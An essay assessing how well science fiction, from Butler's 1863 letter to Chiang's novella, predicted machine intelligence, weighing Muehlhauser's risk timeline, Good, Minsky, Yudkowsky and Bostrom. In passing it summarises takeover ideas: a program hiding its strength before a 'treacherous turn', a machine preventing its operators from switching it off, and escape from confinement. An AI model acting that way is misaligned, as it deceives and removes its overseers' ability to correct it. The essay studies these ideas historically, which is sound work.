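# Science fiction as a source of forecasts about machine intelligence, and how well they fared

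## The stories and how to test them as forecasts

Writers have described thinking machines for more than a century and a half. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines that evolve and displace their makers to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *The Origin of Species* and about eighty years before the first electronic computers. Readers have taken the stories as entertainment, as warnings, and often as forecasts, meaning claims about the future that later events can confirm or refute. Now that people talk to machines every day, many of those claims can be checked.

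Machine intelligence here means a built system, real or fictional, that does what people take to need thought. Most writers would also insist on self-awareness, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *AI*. This definition leaves it out because there is no agreed test for self-awareness, and readers don't need one to check a story's claims about what a machine will do.

Most of the discussion is about twelve works. The dates of the magazine stories come from the *Computers* and *Robots* entries in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

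- 1863: Samuel Butler, "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper about machines as humanity's successors.
- 1909: E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground in the care of a single global Machine, and it breaks down.
- 1921: Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.*, the Czech play (in print from 1920, on stage a year later) that introduced the word "robot"; its artificial workers revolt.
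- 1932: John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution", in which machines design better machines and outlive humanity.
- 1935: Campbell again, under the name Don A. Stuart, "The Machine", in which a machine that provides everything departs for its users' own good.
- 1940 onward: Isaac Asimov's robot stories, whose robots soon acquire three built-in laws, the first against harming people.
- 1946: Murray Leinster (the pen name of Will F. Jenkins), "A Logic Named Joe", in which a networked home computer becomes far too helpful.
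- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands ...", in which robots with orders to serve people and guard them from harm leave them nothing to do.
- 1954: Fredric Brown, "Answer", a one-page story in which the builders of a galaxy-spanning computer ask it whether there is a God.
- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus*, in which the American and Soviet defence computers join up and take control.
- 1968: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film Stanley Kubrick wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew.
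- 2010: Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a novella about people who spend years bringing up digital minds.

Older candidates exist. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) begins with *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), in which an inventor has built a huge frame of wires and word-blocks that would let even an ignorant person produce books of philosophy and law. Jonathan Swift was making fun of the inventors of his day, though, so it would be odd to treat the machine as his forecast. Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, is not a story, but it belongs here because Butler stated the claim directly, as one bearing on the "future prospects of the human race", and because storytellers took it up from him, including Forster, who acknowledged the debt.

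### How a story comes to contain a forecast

Most of these writers did not claim to be predicting the future. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* calls the idea that science fiction is a literature of prediction the most widespread false belief about the genre. It says that writers are interested in what could happen, and that very few have ever claimed to know what will. The Computer History Museum makes the same point about Leinster's story, which looks uncannily like the internet. It says that few writers were trying to predict anything, and that they were mostly telling stories about old themes such as losing control of one's tools.

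A story can still contain a forecast, because its plot depends on assumptions about how the world works. To believe that Williamson's robots would smother the people they protect, a reader has to accept the more general claim that a machine ordered to guard people from harm, and powerful enough to do it, would take the order much further than its makers meant. That claim is true or false regardless of what Williamson had in mind.

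*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) extracts claims from fiction in this way. Its timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI lists Čapek, Williamson and Jones alongside the mathematicians John von Neumann, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, with the idea each contributed. Jones's entry, for the novel *Colossus*, is the idea that an arms race between superpowers could speed up a machine takeover. In the year the novel came out, the non-fiction writer Cade made a similar argument that any nation that let a superior machine make its decisions would come to dominate the others, so some nation would eventually build one. Once both ideas are stated as claims, they can be tested in much the same way, even though one comes from a thriller.

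Forecasts of this sort are nearly always conditional, in the form "if people build such a machine and give it such an order, then this follows." Professional planners use something similar, called a scenario. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* describes scenarios as "alternative plausible stories" about how several variables might interact, not as predictions. According to the same entry, novelists have an advantage over planners because nobody can hold them to account for the details, which leaves them free to cover more ground. This is also a reason to be selective about which details to treat as claims. In John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959), people are still feeding computers packs of punched cards in 2044, but Wyndham probably just needed a computer on the page and described the kind he knew. It seems fairest to test what the plot depends on and ignore most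 of the other details.

The wording of the claim matters just as much, and it should be about as specific as the text was. A friendly reader can make almost any story look like a correct forecast by restating it loosely enough. For example, magazine stories of the 1930s were full of death rays, and armies can now use lasers as weapons, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction rightly calls a dubious vindication.

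### Four kinds of claim

A single story usually makes several claims, and some can prove more accurate than others. Stories about a Moon landing are a convenient example because the outcome is well known and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has collected them.

The most basic claim a story can make is that something is possible. For decades, science fiction writers correctly said that people could travel in space, while respectable scientists regularly argued that they could not.

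How people would reach the Moon is a separate forecast, and the stories did badly on it. Private business builds most of Robert Heinlein's early Moon rockets, and in *Rocket Ship Galileo* (1947) teenage boys do much of the work in a backyard. William Tenn was the exception, giving the job to giant government institutions in 1946.

Stories can also forecast how people would respond to events. Many stories about the first landing leave out its most dramatic feature, that the rest of the world would be watching on television. A few include it, the earliest by Homer Eon Flint in 1918. Some critics think fiction is most useful for exploring these responses. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, granted that the stories offer views of future computers but saw more value in their concern with the social and moral side of new technology.

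The fourth kind of claim is the date. Fiction tends to be casual about dates, often using them only to give the story a setting. Many stories about machine intelligence have no usable date. Campbell's "The Machine", for example, takes place on another planet. *2001* is unusual in having a date in its title, and people have held it to that date ever since. Scientific American (2014) noted that by the film's reckoning people should already be flying to the outer reaches of the solar system.

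Forecasts about thinking machines can be divided into the same three kinds of claim. The first is about what is possible, such as a machine holding a conversation. The second is about how engineers would achieve it, such as by building laws of conduct into the machine's brain. The third is about how people would respond, such as by coming to rely on the machine or worship it. HAL is a forecast that a machine could hold a conversation, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* gives the year in its title. A critic who gives HAL a single overall grade will miss most of what there is to learn.

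### Three verdicts

Each claim counts as borne out if events match it, failed if events contradict it, or open if nobody can test it yet.

Some of the four kinds of claim can fail more easily than others. An undated claim that something is possible can hardly fail unless someone proves it impossible, since its defenders can always ask for more time. If the claim has a date, it fails when the date passes without the thing appearing. A claim about how a thing will happen can be tested when the thing arrives, and fails if it came about in another way. A claim about how people will respond can be tested a little later, once they have the thing. A conditional claim can't be tested until its condition is met. No government is known to have handed its nuclear arsenal to a computer, so the central warning of *Colossus* remains untested, and the absence of a computer dictator does not refute it. "Answer",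 which involves 96 billion inhabited planets, is even further from being tested.

In August 1964 the New York Times printed *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), an essay about life fifty years later. It is a small example of how the verdicts work, and it is easier to handle than a story because it has a date and Asimov meant what he said, though he hedged it with "I don't know, but I can guess." He wrote that robots in 2014 would exist but would "neither be common nor very good".

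The prediction that robots would exist came true, but it was a safe one, because General Motors had put an industrial robot arm to work in New Jersey in 1961.

Asimov's forecast that robots would not be "very good" in 2014 also holds up. In June 2015 the US Defense Department's research agency gave a $2 million prize to the best robot in a contest of opening doors, crossing rubble and turning valves. Fortune (2015) compared the winner's nimbleness to a toddler's and reported that many entrants had trouble staying upright. The contest took place a year after the forecast's date, but robots are unlikely to have been better in 2014. One could object that the welding arms in car factories were very good at welding.

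Whether robots were "common" in 2014 is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as a robot. The International Federation of Robotics (2015) put the number of industrial robots in use at over 1.5 million. Robohub's *IFR predicts double digit growth for service robots through 2018* (2015) reported the federation's figure of 4.7 million robots sold for personal use in 2014, including floor cleaners and lawn mowers, or roughly one for every 1,500 people on Earth. Someone who owned a robot vacuum cleaner might well have called robots common. But Asimov described a "large, clumsy, slow-moving" housemaid that could tidy a room, work the appliances and sort rubbish from things worth keeping. No shop sold one in 2014, so his claim that robots would not be common is borne out on the reading that his own text supports.

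It is less clear how much credit Asimov deserves. Not everyone at the time was cautious about machines. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But Asimov was not consistently cautious himself. Later in the same essay he predicted that by 2014 machines would be able to do all but a few routine jobs better than any human being, which was not true that year. He also wrongly predicted that household appliances would run on radioisotope batteries by then and that nuclear fission would supply well over half of humanity's power.

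Asimov's reviewers sometimes gave him more credit than his text supports. Scientific American credited him with foreseeing the widespread use of nuclear power, but it left out the number in his fission claim and so counted a miss as a hit. The BBC's *World's Fair* (2014) took his "miniaturized" computers to be smartphones, though he had proposed them as the brains of robots, and so credited him with a prediction he hadn't made.

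### What today's AI is

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They split the text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each piece that could come next, and training then adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers to make the piece that did come next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over a large share of everything people have written, including science fiction. This first stage, pretraining, produces a program that can plausibly continue any text but has no settled character or purpose. In the later stage, post-training, developers shape the model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that human or automatic judges prefer, and setting it problems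 in mathematics or programming where software can check the result.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that carries out some of what it writes as commands, such as running a program, searching the web or sending a message. The software returns the result to the model as more text, the model writes its next step, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. Several agents can divide a job among themselves. Most of these systems have no body and run in data centres on the same machinery that serves millions of other users. Developers train them towards the desired behaviour, rather than programming it line by line, and then test how they actually behave.

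### Whose stories these are

Eleven of the twelve works are in English, and men wrote all of them. Most of the wider pool of stories is also by American and British writers, and a large part of it comes from a handful of American magazines. This matters for the testing because writers who agree may not have reached their views independently. Campbell, who wrote two of the twelve, later edited *Astounding*, where he published Leinster's story, Williamson's and much of Asimov's robot series. Asimov insisted that Campbell co-created the robots' three laws. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Campbell may also have suggested the ending of Williamson's sequel. When several stories from *Astounding* share an assumption about machines, they should probably count as fewer separate forecasts than there are stories.

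The reference works also favour fiction in English. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they warn of a possible bias towards dystopia in a body of work written mostly by young white men. The first edition of the standard encyclopedia, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, started from the rule that any writer with a science fiction book in English before 1978 would get an entry, according to its *Notes on Content*. A Russian or Japanese story whose forecasts were all correct could easily be missing from the usual lists.

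In *World Soul*, a 1964 Soviet novel by Mikhail Emtsev and Eremei Parnov, a supercomputer absorbs everyone's identity and returns the pieces mixed up. In "Codemus" (1967), by the Norwegian writer Tor Åge Bringsværd, citizens have a portable terminal much like a smartphone.

The main exception to the English-language rule is Stanisław Lem, who wrote in Poland from the 1950s onward and whose robot fables began to appear in English in book form in 1974. As Franklin describes the novels, *The Invincible* (1964) is about a devastating, wholly inorganic intelligence that arose by evolution, and in *Fiasco* (1986) a crew wrongly trusts its computer to be rational, which helps to destroy the only other minds that humans have found. Lem had read his American and British colleagues, and in a 1969 essay, "Robots in Science Fiction", he attacked the facile way most of the genre, especially their work,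 dealt with thinking machines.

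## The case that science fiction foresaw machine intelligence

Lem thought most stories about thinking machines were facile, but several scientists who worked on such machines had a higher opinion of them. In its strongest form, their view is that storytellers reached some of the main ideas about machine intelligence before scientists did, and that this was more than luck. A writer who puts a thinking machine in a story has to decide what it does next and how the people around it respond, whereas an engineer can stop thinking about the machine once it works. On this view, writers could be wrong about the engineering and very bad at predicting dates, and still be the first to notice what a thinking machine might lead to.

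### Butler's argument

Butler read Darwin's *The Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand, and in 1863 he applied it to machinery. His letter is full of jokes, but there is a chain of reasoning underneath them:

1. Machines have developed from simple ancestors, as animals have. Butler traced them from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day, and noted that they had changed far faster than any plant or animal.
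2. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People keep building the designs that serve them and drop the rest.
3. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race".
4. Machines can't yet reproduce by themselves, so people feed them, repair them and build the next ones. More people spend their lives on this every day.
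5. People's own interests keep the process going, so in time the machines will hold "the real supremacy over the world".

Butler's argument depends on people continuing to prefer better machines to worse ones, not on machines being hostile or wanting anything. He expected people to live comfortably under the machines, as horses and dogs do under people, because the machines would still need them and so would treat them kindly. He nevertheless recommended destroying every machine immediately, and added that if people found this impossible, it proved they were already enslaved.

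The third step looks weakest. A governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady, but Butler gives no reason why adding more such devices should ever amount to thought. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the steps before it, because people can tend something without obeying it, as farmers do with sheep.

Butler turned the argument into fiction in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel set in a country that has given up machinery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book on self-reproducing machines, describes what he added. To the objection that no machine gives birth to another, Butler replied that machines reproduce as a group, much as flowers need bees to reproduce, and that machines already made nearly all other machines. He also made the economics more explicit, arguing that people put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it pays,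 and that the machines in effect live off that belief like parasites. He thought people might degenerate physically, because machines would let the weak do as well as the strong.

It is unclear how far Butler believed any of this. Characters speak these lines in the novel, though Taylor and Dorin take them as his own thinking because the lines develop his earlier essays. But in 1865 he had also argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs which make their users stronger and cleverer, and because he published both forecasts, he was likely to be right about one of them.

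Samuel Butler was not quite the first to have this idea. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, explaining Darwin to magazine readers, compared natural selection to the way people improve boats, and imagined what would happen "if boats could engender". Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that could learn. It had wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever its two wheels turned together, so that one movement came to set off the other. Marshall thought such machines might make others like themselves and evolve by natural selection. His account is at least as good as anything in Butler's *Erewhon* and more specific about the mechanism, but nobody published it in the scholarly literature until 1994. Fiction may have been ahead partly because novelists could publish speculations that scholars shared only with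 friends.

### Machines that design machines

Self-improvement, in which a machine designs a better machine or a better version of itself, did more than any other idea to connect the stories with later science. Taylor and Dorin find it in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), in which machines stop needing people to service them and begin to design their own offspring. In Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines facing an alien invasion design a superintelligent machine, which leads to successively better ones. Taylor and Dorin say that these stories, along with Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), present self-design as a way to speed up machine evolution.

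Some serious thinkers had not gone this far. In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall argued that no inventor expects a machine to produce other inventions more complex than itself. In the same year as "Automata", the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies that could build copies of themselves, a bolder idea than most in the magazines. But he assumed that people would keep artificial life as a helper and would not let it evolve freely outside experiments. Wright's plot depended on dropping that assumption, which he had no reason to make.

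In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that there is a critical level of complexity below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that level, each machine can build a more complex one, so the process may become "explosive". Magazine writers had imagined this well before he did, but he offered a reason, missing from their stories, to think it might be true.

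Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage, referred explicitly to Butler's work when he discussed the subject.

### Muehlhauser's timeline

The nearest thing to a scoresheet for this view is Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. It has thirteen dated entries from 1863 to 1993, for ideas that he judged new and significant. Four of the entries credit fiction first:

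- 1921, *R.U.R.*: robots could destroy humanity.
- 1947, "With Folded Hands ...": human values are so complicated that a machine with a simple, kindly order may carry it out in a way nobody wanted.
- 1966, *Colossus*: an arms race could hasten a machine takeover, which would probably end with a single power in charge.
- 1977, *The Adolescence of P-1*, a novel by Thomas J. Ryan: a self-improving program could spread secretly through computer networks and hide its strength until it was ready to turn on people.

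The first of the other nine entries comes from Butler's letter. Von Neumann has one entry, on machines that build more complex machines, and Turing has one, on a rapid takeover. The British mathematician I. J. Good has three. In 1959 he wrote that machines designing better machines would set off an "explosion", so it was important to give them the aim of serving people. In 1970 he warned that a clever machine could prevent its operators from switching it off, and in 1982 he suggested building a superintelligent machine first and asking it to solve ethics. Julius Lukasiewicz (1974) doubted that people could predict what such a machine would lead to. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) argued that humanity may need intelligent machines to survive other dangers. The last entry is a 1993 essay in which Vernor Vinge argued that locking a superintelligent machine away would not work.

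Four out of thirteen is a respectable score for novelists and a playwright, but it doesn't suggest that fiction usually came first. Taylor and Dorin's history would raise the score. Wright and Campbell wrote about machines designing better machines before von Neumann or Good did, and Muehlhauser mentions Campbell's story only as further reading under Butler. Good's 1970 entry includes the idea that a world of unconscious machines would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest. George Eliot had imagined much the same in 1879, in a chapter about a planet full of machines that hold "mute discussions" with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". *Colossus* would lower the score, because it really tied with Cade's non-fiction.

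The 1947 entry is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view. In a comment under the timeline, Muehlhauser quoted a 1974 paper by Versenyi, *Can Robots Be Moral?*, about Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm people. Versenyi argued that the rule will not work unless the robot also has almost unlimited knowledge of what is good or bad for people in any situation. It took twenty-seven years for an academic argument to arrive at roughly the problem that Williamson had made into a plot. (Versenyi may have had predecessors whom Muehlhauser didn't quote.)

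A reader called Dmytry objected that the timeline was "a cherry picked set", because it left out all the intelligent people who did not believe in these dangers. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the ideas before 1993. Dmytry replied that people don't bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular.

The objection applies to Muehlhauser's choice of ideas as well as to the missing sceptics. He started from ideas he considered important in 2012 and looked for where they first appeared. When another reader proposed adding *The Terminator*, he answered that he could think of no important new idea in it. A list made this way will contain only apparent successes, and it can't show how many other ideas in the same stories came to nothing. To find that out, someone would have to start from the stories and count the misses as well.

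The objection is weaker against the claim about who came first. Choosing ideas for their importance doesn't obviously favour novelists over mathematicians, and if Williamson had an idea before the scholars did, it makes no difference why the idea is on the list. But writers who try out every kind of machine will be first to many ideas through sheer variety. Muehlhauser also reads some of the fiction generously. His 1977 entry uses the phrase "treacherous turn", which he took from a then-unpublished book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Readers of Ryan's novel in 1977 could easily have missed its general warning.

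Muehlhauser had also hoped to find a good idea in the search that he hadn't met elsewhere, but he did not. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to search old fiction for overlooked warnings, although later writers on AI may have already absorbed its best ideas.

### Scientists who read the stories

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known version of the argument for machine self-improvement. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

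Good then answered a story as he would have answered a colleague's objection. In the story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could avoid this problem by gradually improving itself with new equipment. He was less patient with B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He argued that if a machine could match a person's intelligence, one costing twice as much could probably far exceed it.

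The Bowden case is a good example of the view that storytellers see further because they have to continue the story, but it doesn't show that Good got his idea from a story. His three references for the intelligence explosion are all to his own earlier writings, the first a 1951 book review. Some of his most impressive guesses were about engineering. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a vast artificial neural network, learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language with ease. A modern large language model is closer to that description than to Asimov's robots with their built-in laws.

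Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, said in an interview for Web of Stories that he had generally read very little except science fiction and science, and he named H. G. Wells, Aldous Huxley, Asimov and Robert Heinlein. In an epilogue to Vinge's *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and would instead describe what they wanted to "intention-understanding programs", which would write the code. Many programmers now work in more or less this way. Minsky thought it dangerous, because the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more likely it is to misread the goal. He thought the greatest danger would come from programs that could increase their own powers, since a slight accident of design would be enough to make them put their goals ahead of people's. He illustrated his warnings with "With Folded Hands ...",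 *Colossus*, HAL and *True Names* itself.

Researchers also influenced science fiction. Discover credits Minsky with influencing both Asimov and HAL, so when Minsky cited HAL as a warning, he was partly citing an idea he had helped shape. But according to Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky*, Minsky recalled that Asimov had declined to see the robots at MIT for fear that "this boring realism" would weigh down his imagination.

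Vinge, a novelist and member of the mathematical sciences department at San Diego State University, used the word "singularity" for the point at which technology creates minds greater than human ones, beyond which people can no longer foresee events. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel its effects. The most technically careful of them, who try to write specific stories about everything technology may do, had begun to find "an opaque wall across the future". He had already written in a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that the singularity troubled a number of writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible.

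This argument is weaker than the one about following consequences, because writers may find the future hard to imagine for reasons unrelated to machines.

His essay does show how thoroughly the two literatures had mixed. Nine of its thirty listed sources are works of fiction. Vinge cites three stories and his own column to support the claim that awareness of the coming change had spread between the 1960s and the 1980s. The physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote one of those stories under a pseudonym. Vinge also thought fiction's head start was shrinking. When he began writing, his ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay felt more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

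### Clarke on prophets

Arthur C. Clarke made the boldest statement of the case in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a passage that Arsov (2025) reproduces, he wrote that a critical reading of science fiction is "essential training" for anyone who wants to look more than ten years ahead. He suggested that almost all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of science fiction, though he did not suggest that more than one per cent of its readers would be reliable prophets.

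These two statements are compatible, and people who quote only the second get the wrong impression. Suppose 100 of 10,000 science fiction readers are reliable prophets, and hardly anyone else is. Clarke would be right on both counts, but a randomly chosen reader would still have a 99% chance of being an unreliable forecaster. So even if the claim is true, it gives no reason to trust a particular story.

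Clarke gave two reasons why reliable prophets would read science fiction. The first is that people can hardly imagine the facts of the future from nothing, so they need to know the fantasies of the past. If that is right, reading the stories should improve a person's forecasts. The second is that anyone with enough imagination to judge the future realistically would be drawn to science fiction anyway. In that case, the reading is only a sign of a talent the person already had. Clarke gave no figures for either reason and did not say who counts as a reliable prophet.

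Some of Clarke's later judgements don't fit the claim well. According to Taylor and Dorin, he called Bernal's 1929 book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made", but that book was speculation by a working scientist, not a story. Clarke had all the training he recommended, yet in an article published by Caltech he predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and they did not.

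## The case that stories mislead forecasters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have argued that reading science fiction can make people worse at judging the future, whereas Clarke thought it helped. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so neither wanted to play down the danger.

### Stories recalled as evidence

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to the subject of advanced AI, more than half first asked if he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalizing from fictional evidence, a phrase that LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* dates to a talk he gave in 2003. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why this reasoning is wrong.

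A historical case is evidence about the world because it happened, whereas an author chooses a story's events because they make good reading. Ten films about machine revolts therefore can't be counted as ten cases of machine revolt, just as detective novels can't be used to estimate the murder rate.

Authors also can't express uncertainty the way a forecaster can. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. In an ordinary story the author has to pick one, so the reader sees a single complete future with no sign of how many others were as likely.

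Few people believe the films literally. Yudkowsky noted that *Terminator* viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when he asked people to suppose someone built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state.

Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as evidence that Vinge did not expect brain-computer links to make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone who did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not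 include Vinge's best forecast.

A story can still be weak evidence of what its author expected. Researchers can also check a story's claims against events, since that doesn't involve drawing conclusions about the world from the story, which is what Yudkowsky objects to.

He thought that stories also do harm by determining which possibilities people discuss. He called the future shown in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so a 100-bit proposition starts with odds of about one to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, and after another ten they are 256 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the idea worth considering, and a person who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step. The figure of 100 is only an illustration,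 but any very specific future has the same problem.

Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. The question leaves out every future that nobody has filmed. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* similarly complains that everyone knows from the movies what to do when robots wake up, but not what to do if "human-made algorithms take over without ever waking up".

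Yudkowsky's evidence that stories mislead forecasters came mostly from his own conversations. He also relied on experiments in which briefly seeing a single word affected people's later judgements, but other laboratories have since failed to replicate several famous experiments of this kind. He had no measurement of how much a film changes anyone's estimates, or for how long.

### The good-story bias

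In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described what he called the good-story bias. If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that outcome may be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an army of robots.

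Most plots need a conflict, an opponent the audience can understand, and some chance that the heroes will win. A machine so much more capable than people that there is no fight provides none of these.

Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias might raise the estimated total risk of catastrophe. People would have to give less credence to robot wars, but more to disasters they had dismissed as too dull or too sudden to be real. In the same paper he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, below 25%.

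His argument is conditional, and he offered no data to show that fiction shapes people's intuitions in this way. He described the psychology of risk as a "rather messy field".

The bias seems to fit Hollywood better than it fits the twelve works listed earlier. The machines win in *Colossus*, people are helpless in "With Folded Hands ...", and humanity dies out in "The Last Evolution". In "The Machine Stops", the machine breaks down and there is no enemy. Perhaps magazines could run unhappy endings because each issue had several other stories.

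But even these works are not mainly about duller possibilities, such as a machine intelligence that is fairly useful, often makes mundane mistakes, and causes disagreements at work. Chiang's novella comes closest, because a company closing and software going out of date cause much of the trouble in it.

### How detail makes a story convincing

A story needs details, and each one makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a story makes eight independent claims about the future, each 70% likely to be right. The probability that all eight are right is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6%. Even if each claim were 90% likely, the probability would be only 43%. Yet a reader will probably find the story more convincing with all eight claims than with two, because the details help explain how one event leads to another.

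The underlying error is known as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things to be more probable together than one of them is alone. That is impossible, since every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people make this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Between 80% and 90% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". They judged probability by how closely each statement resembled the description of Linda, and the longer statement sounds more like her.

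Some critics think participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answers reasonable. The error also becomes much less common when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

Another of the experiments used professional forecasters, and its result is harder to explain away. In 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and gave higher figures. In another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky noted that each group saw only one statement, so the first group can't have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, just as a plot gives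 reasons for its ending. Yudkowsky suggested that readers ask how many details their favourite futurist adds.

How much this counts against stories depends on how a critic scores them. At least one of the eight claims in the story will almost certainly be wrong, but on average between five and six will be right, which is another reason to score each claim separately.

The 6% figure is also correct only if the details are independent, which they usually aren't in a well-made story. In *Colossus*, for example, once the computers control the missiles, it is much easier to believe they can give orders to governments. Such links can raise the probability of the whole story well above 6%, though never above 70%, the probability of a single claim.

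### Minds greater than the writer's

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that when he described the plot to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee first, and Campbell bought that story, "Bookworm, Run!", for his magazine *Analog*. Vinge planned to write the important story, about the human, afterwards.

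Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a character much more intelligent than any human. *Vinge's Law* reproduces a passage in which he recalled that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know exactly what such a character would do, an author would have to be that intelligent too. Vinge said that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could, and that people would be in the dog's position once greater minds existed.

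Vinge concluded that writers should keep characters with superhuman minds offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he described two methods of his own. In one, an enormous disaster pushes civilisation back to a level of technology he could describe. In the other, which he used in *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, zones of the galaxy limit how far technology can advance. A reader who took the disasters as Vinge's forecast would be misled, because he needed them to keep superhuman minds out of the plot.

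Yudkowsky, quoted in *Vinge's Law*, listed some ways authors can cheat to make a character seem clever: they can plant a useful object several chapters before the hero needs it, choose only puzzles the hero can solve, or declare that a clever-sounding plan works. The last is the most misleading for a forecaster, because plans that sound clever often fail. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can also solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But that character is only faster than the author. Vinge called this kind of mind weakly superhuman, and doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about this weaker kind.

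Greater minds are still partly predictable. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did, but they knew it would try to win. Suppose someone assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the person overlooked, whereas one by the random program is probably a blunder.

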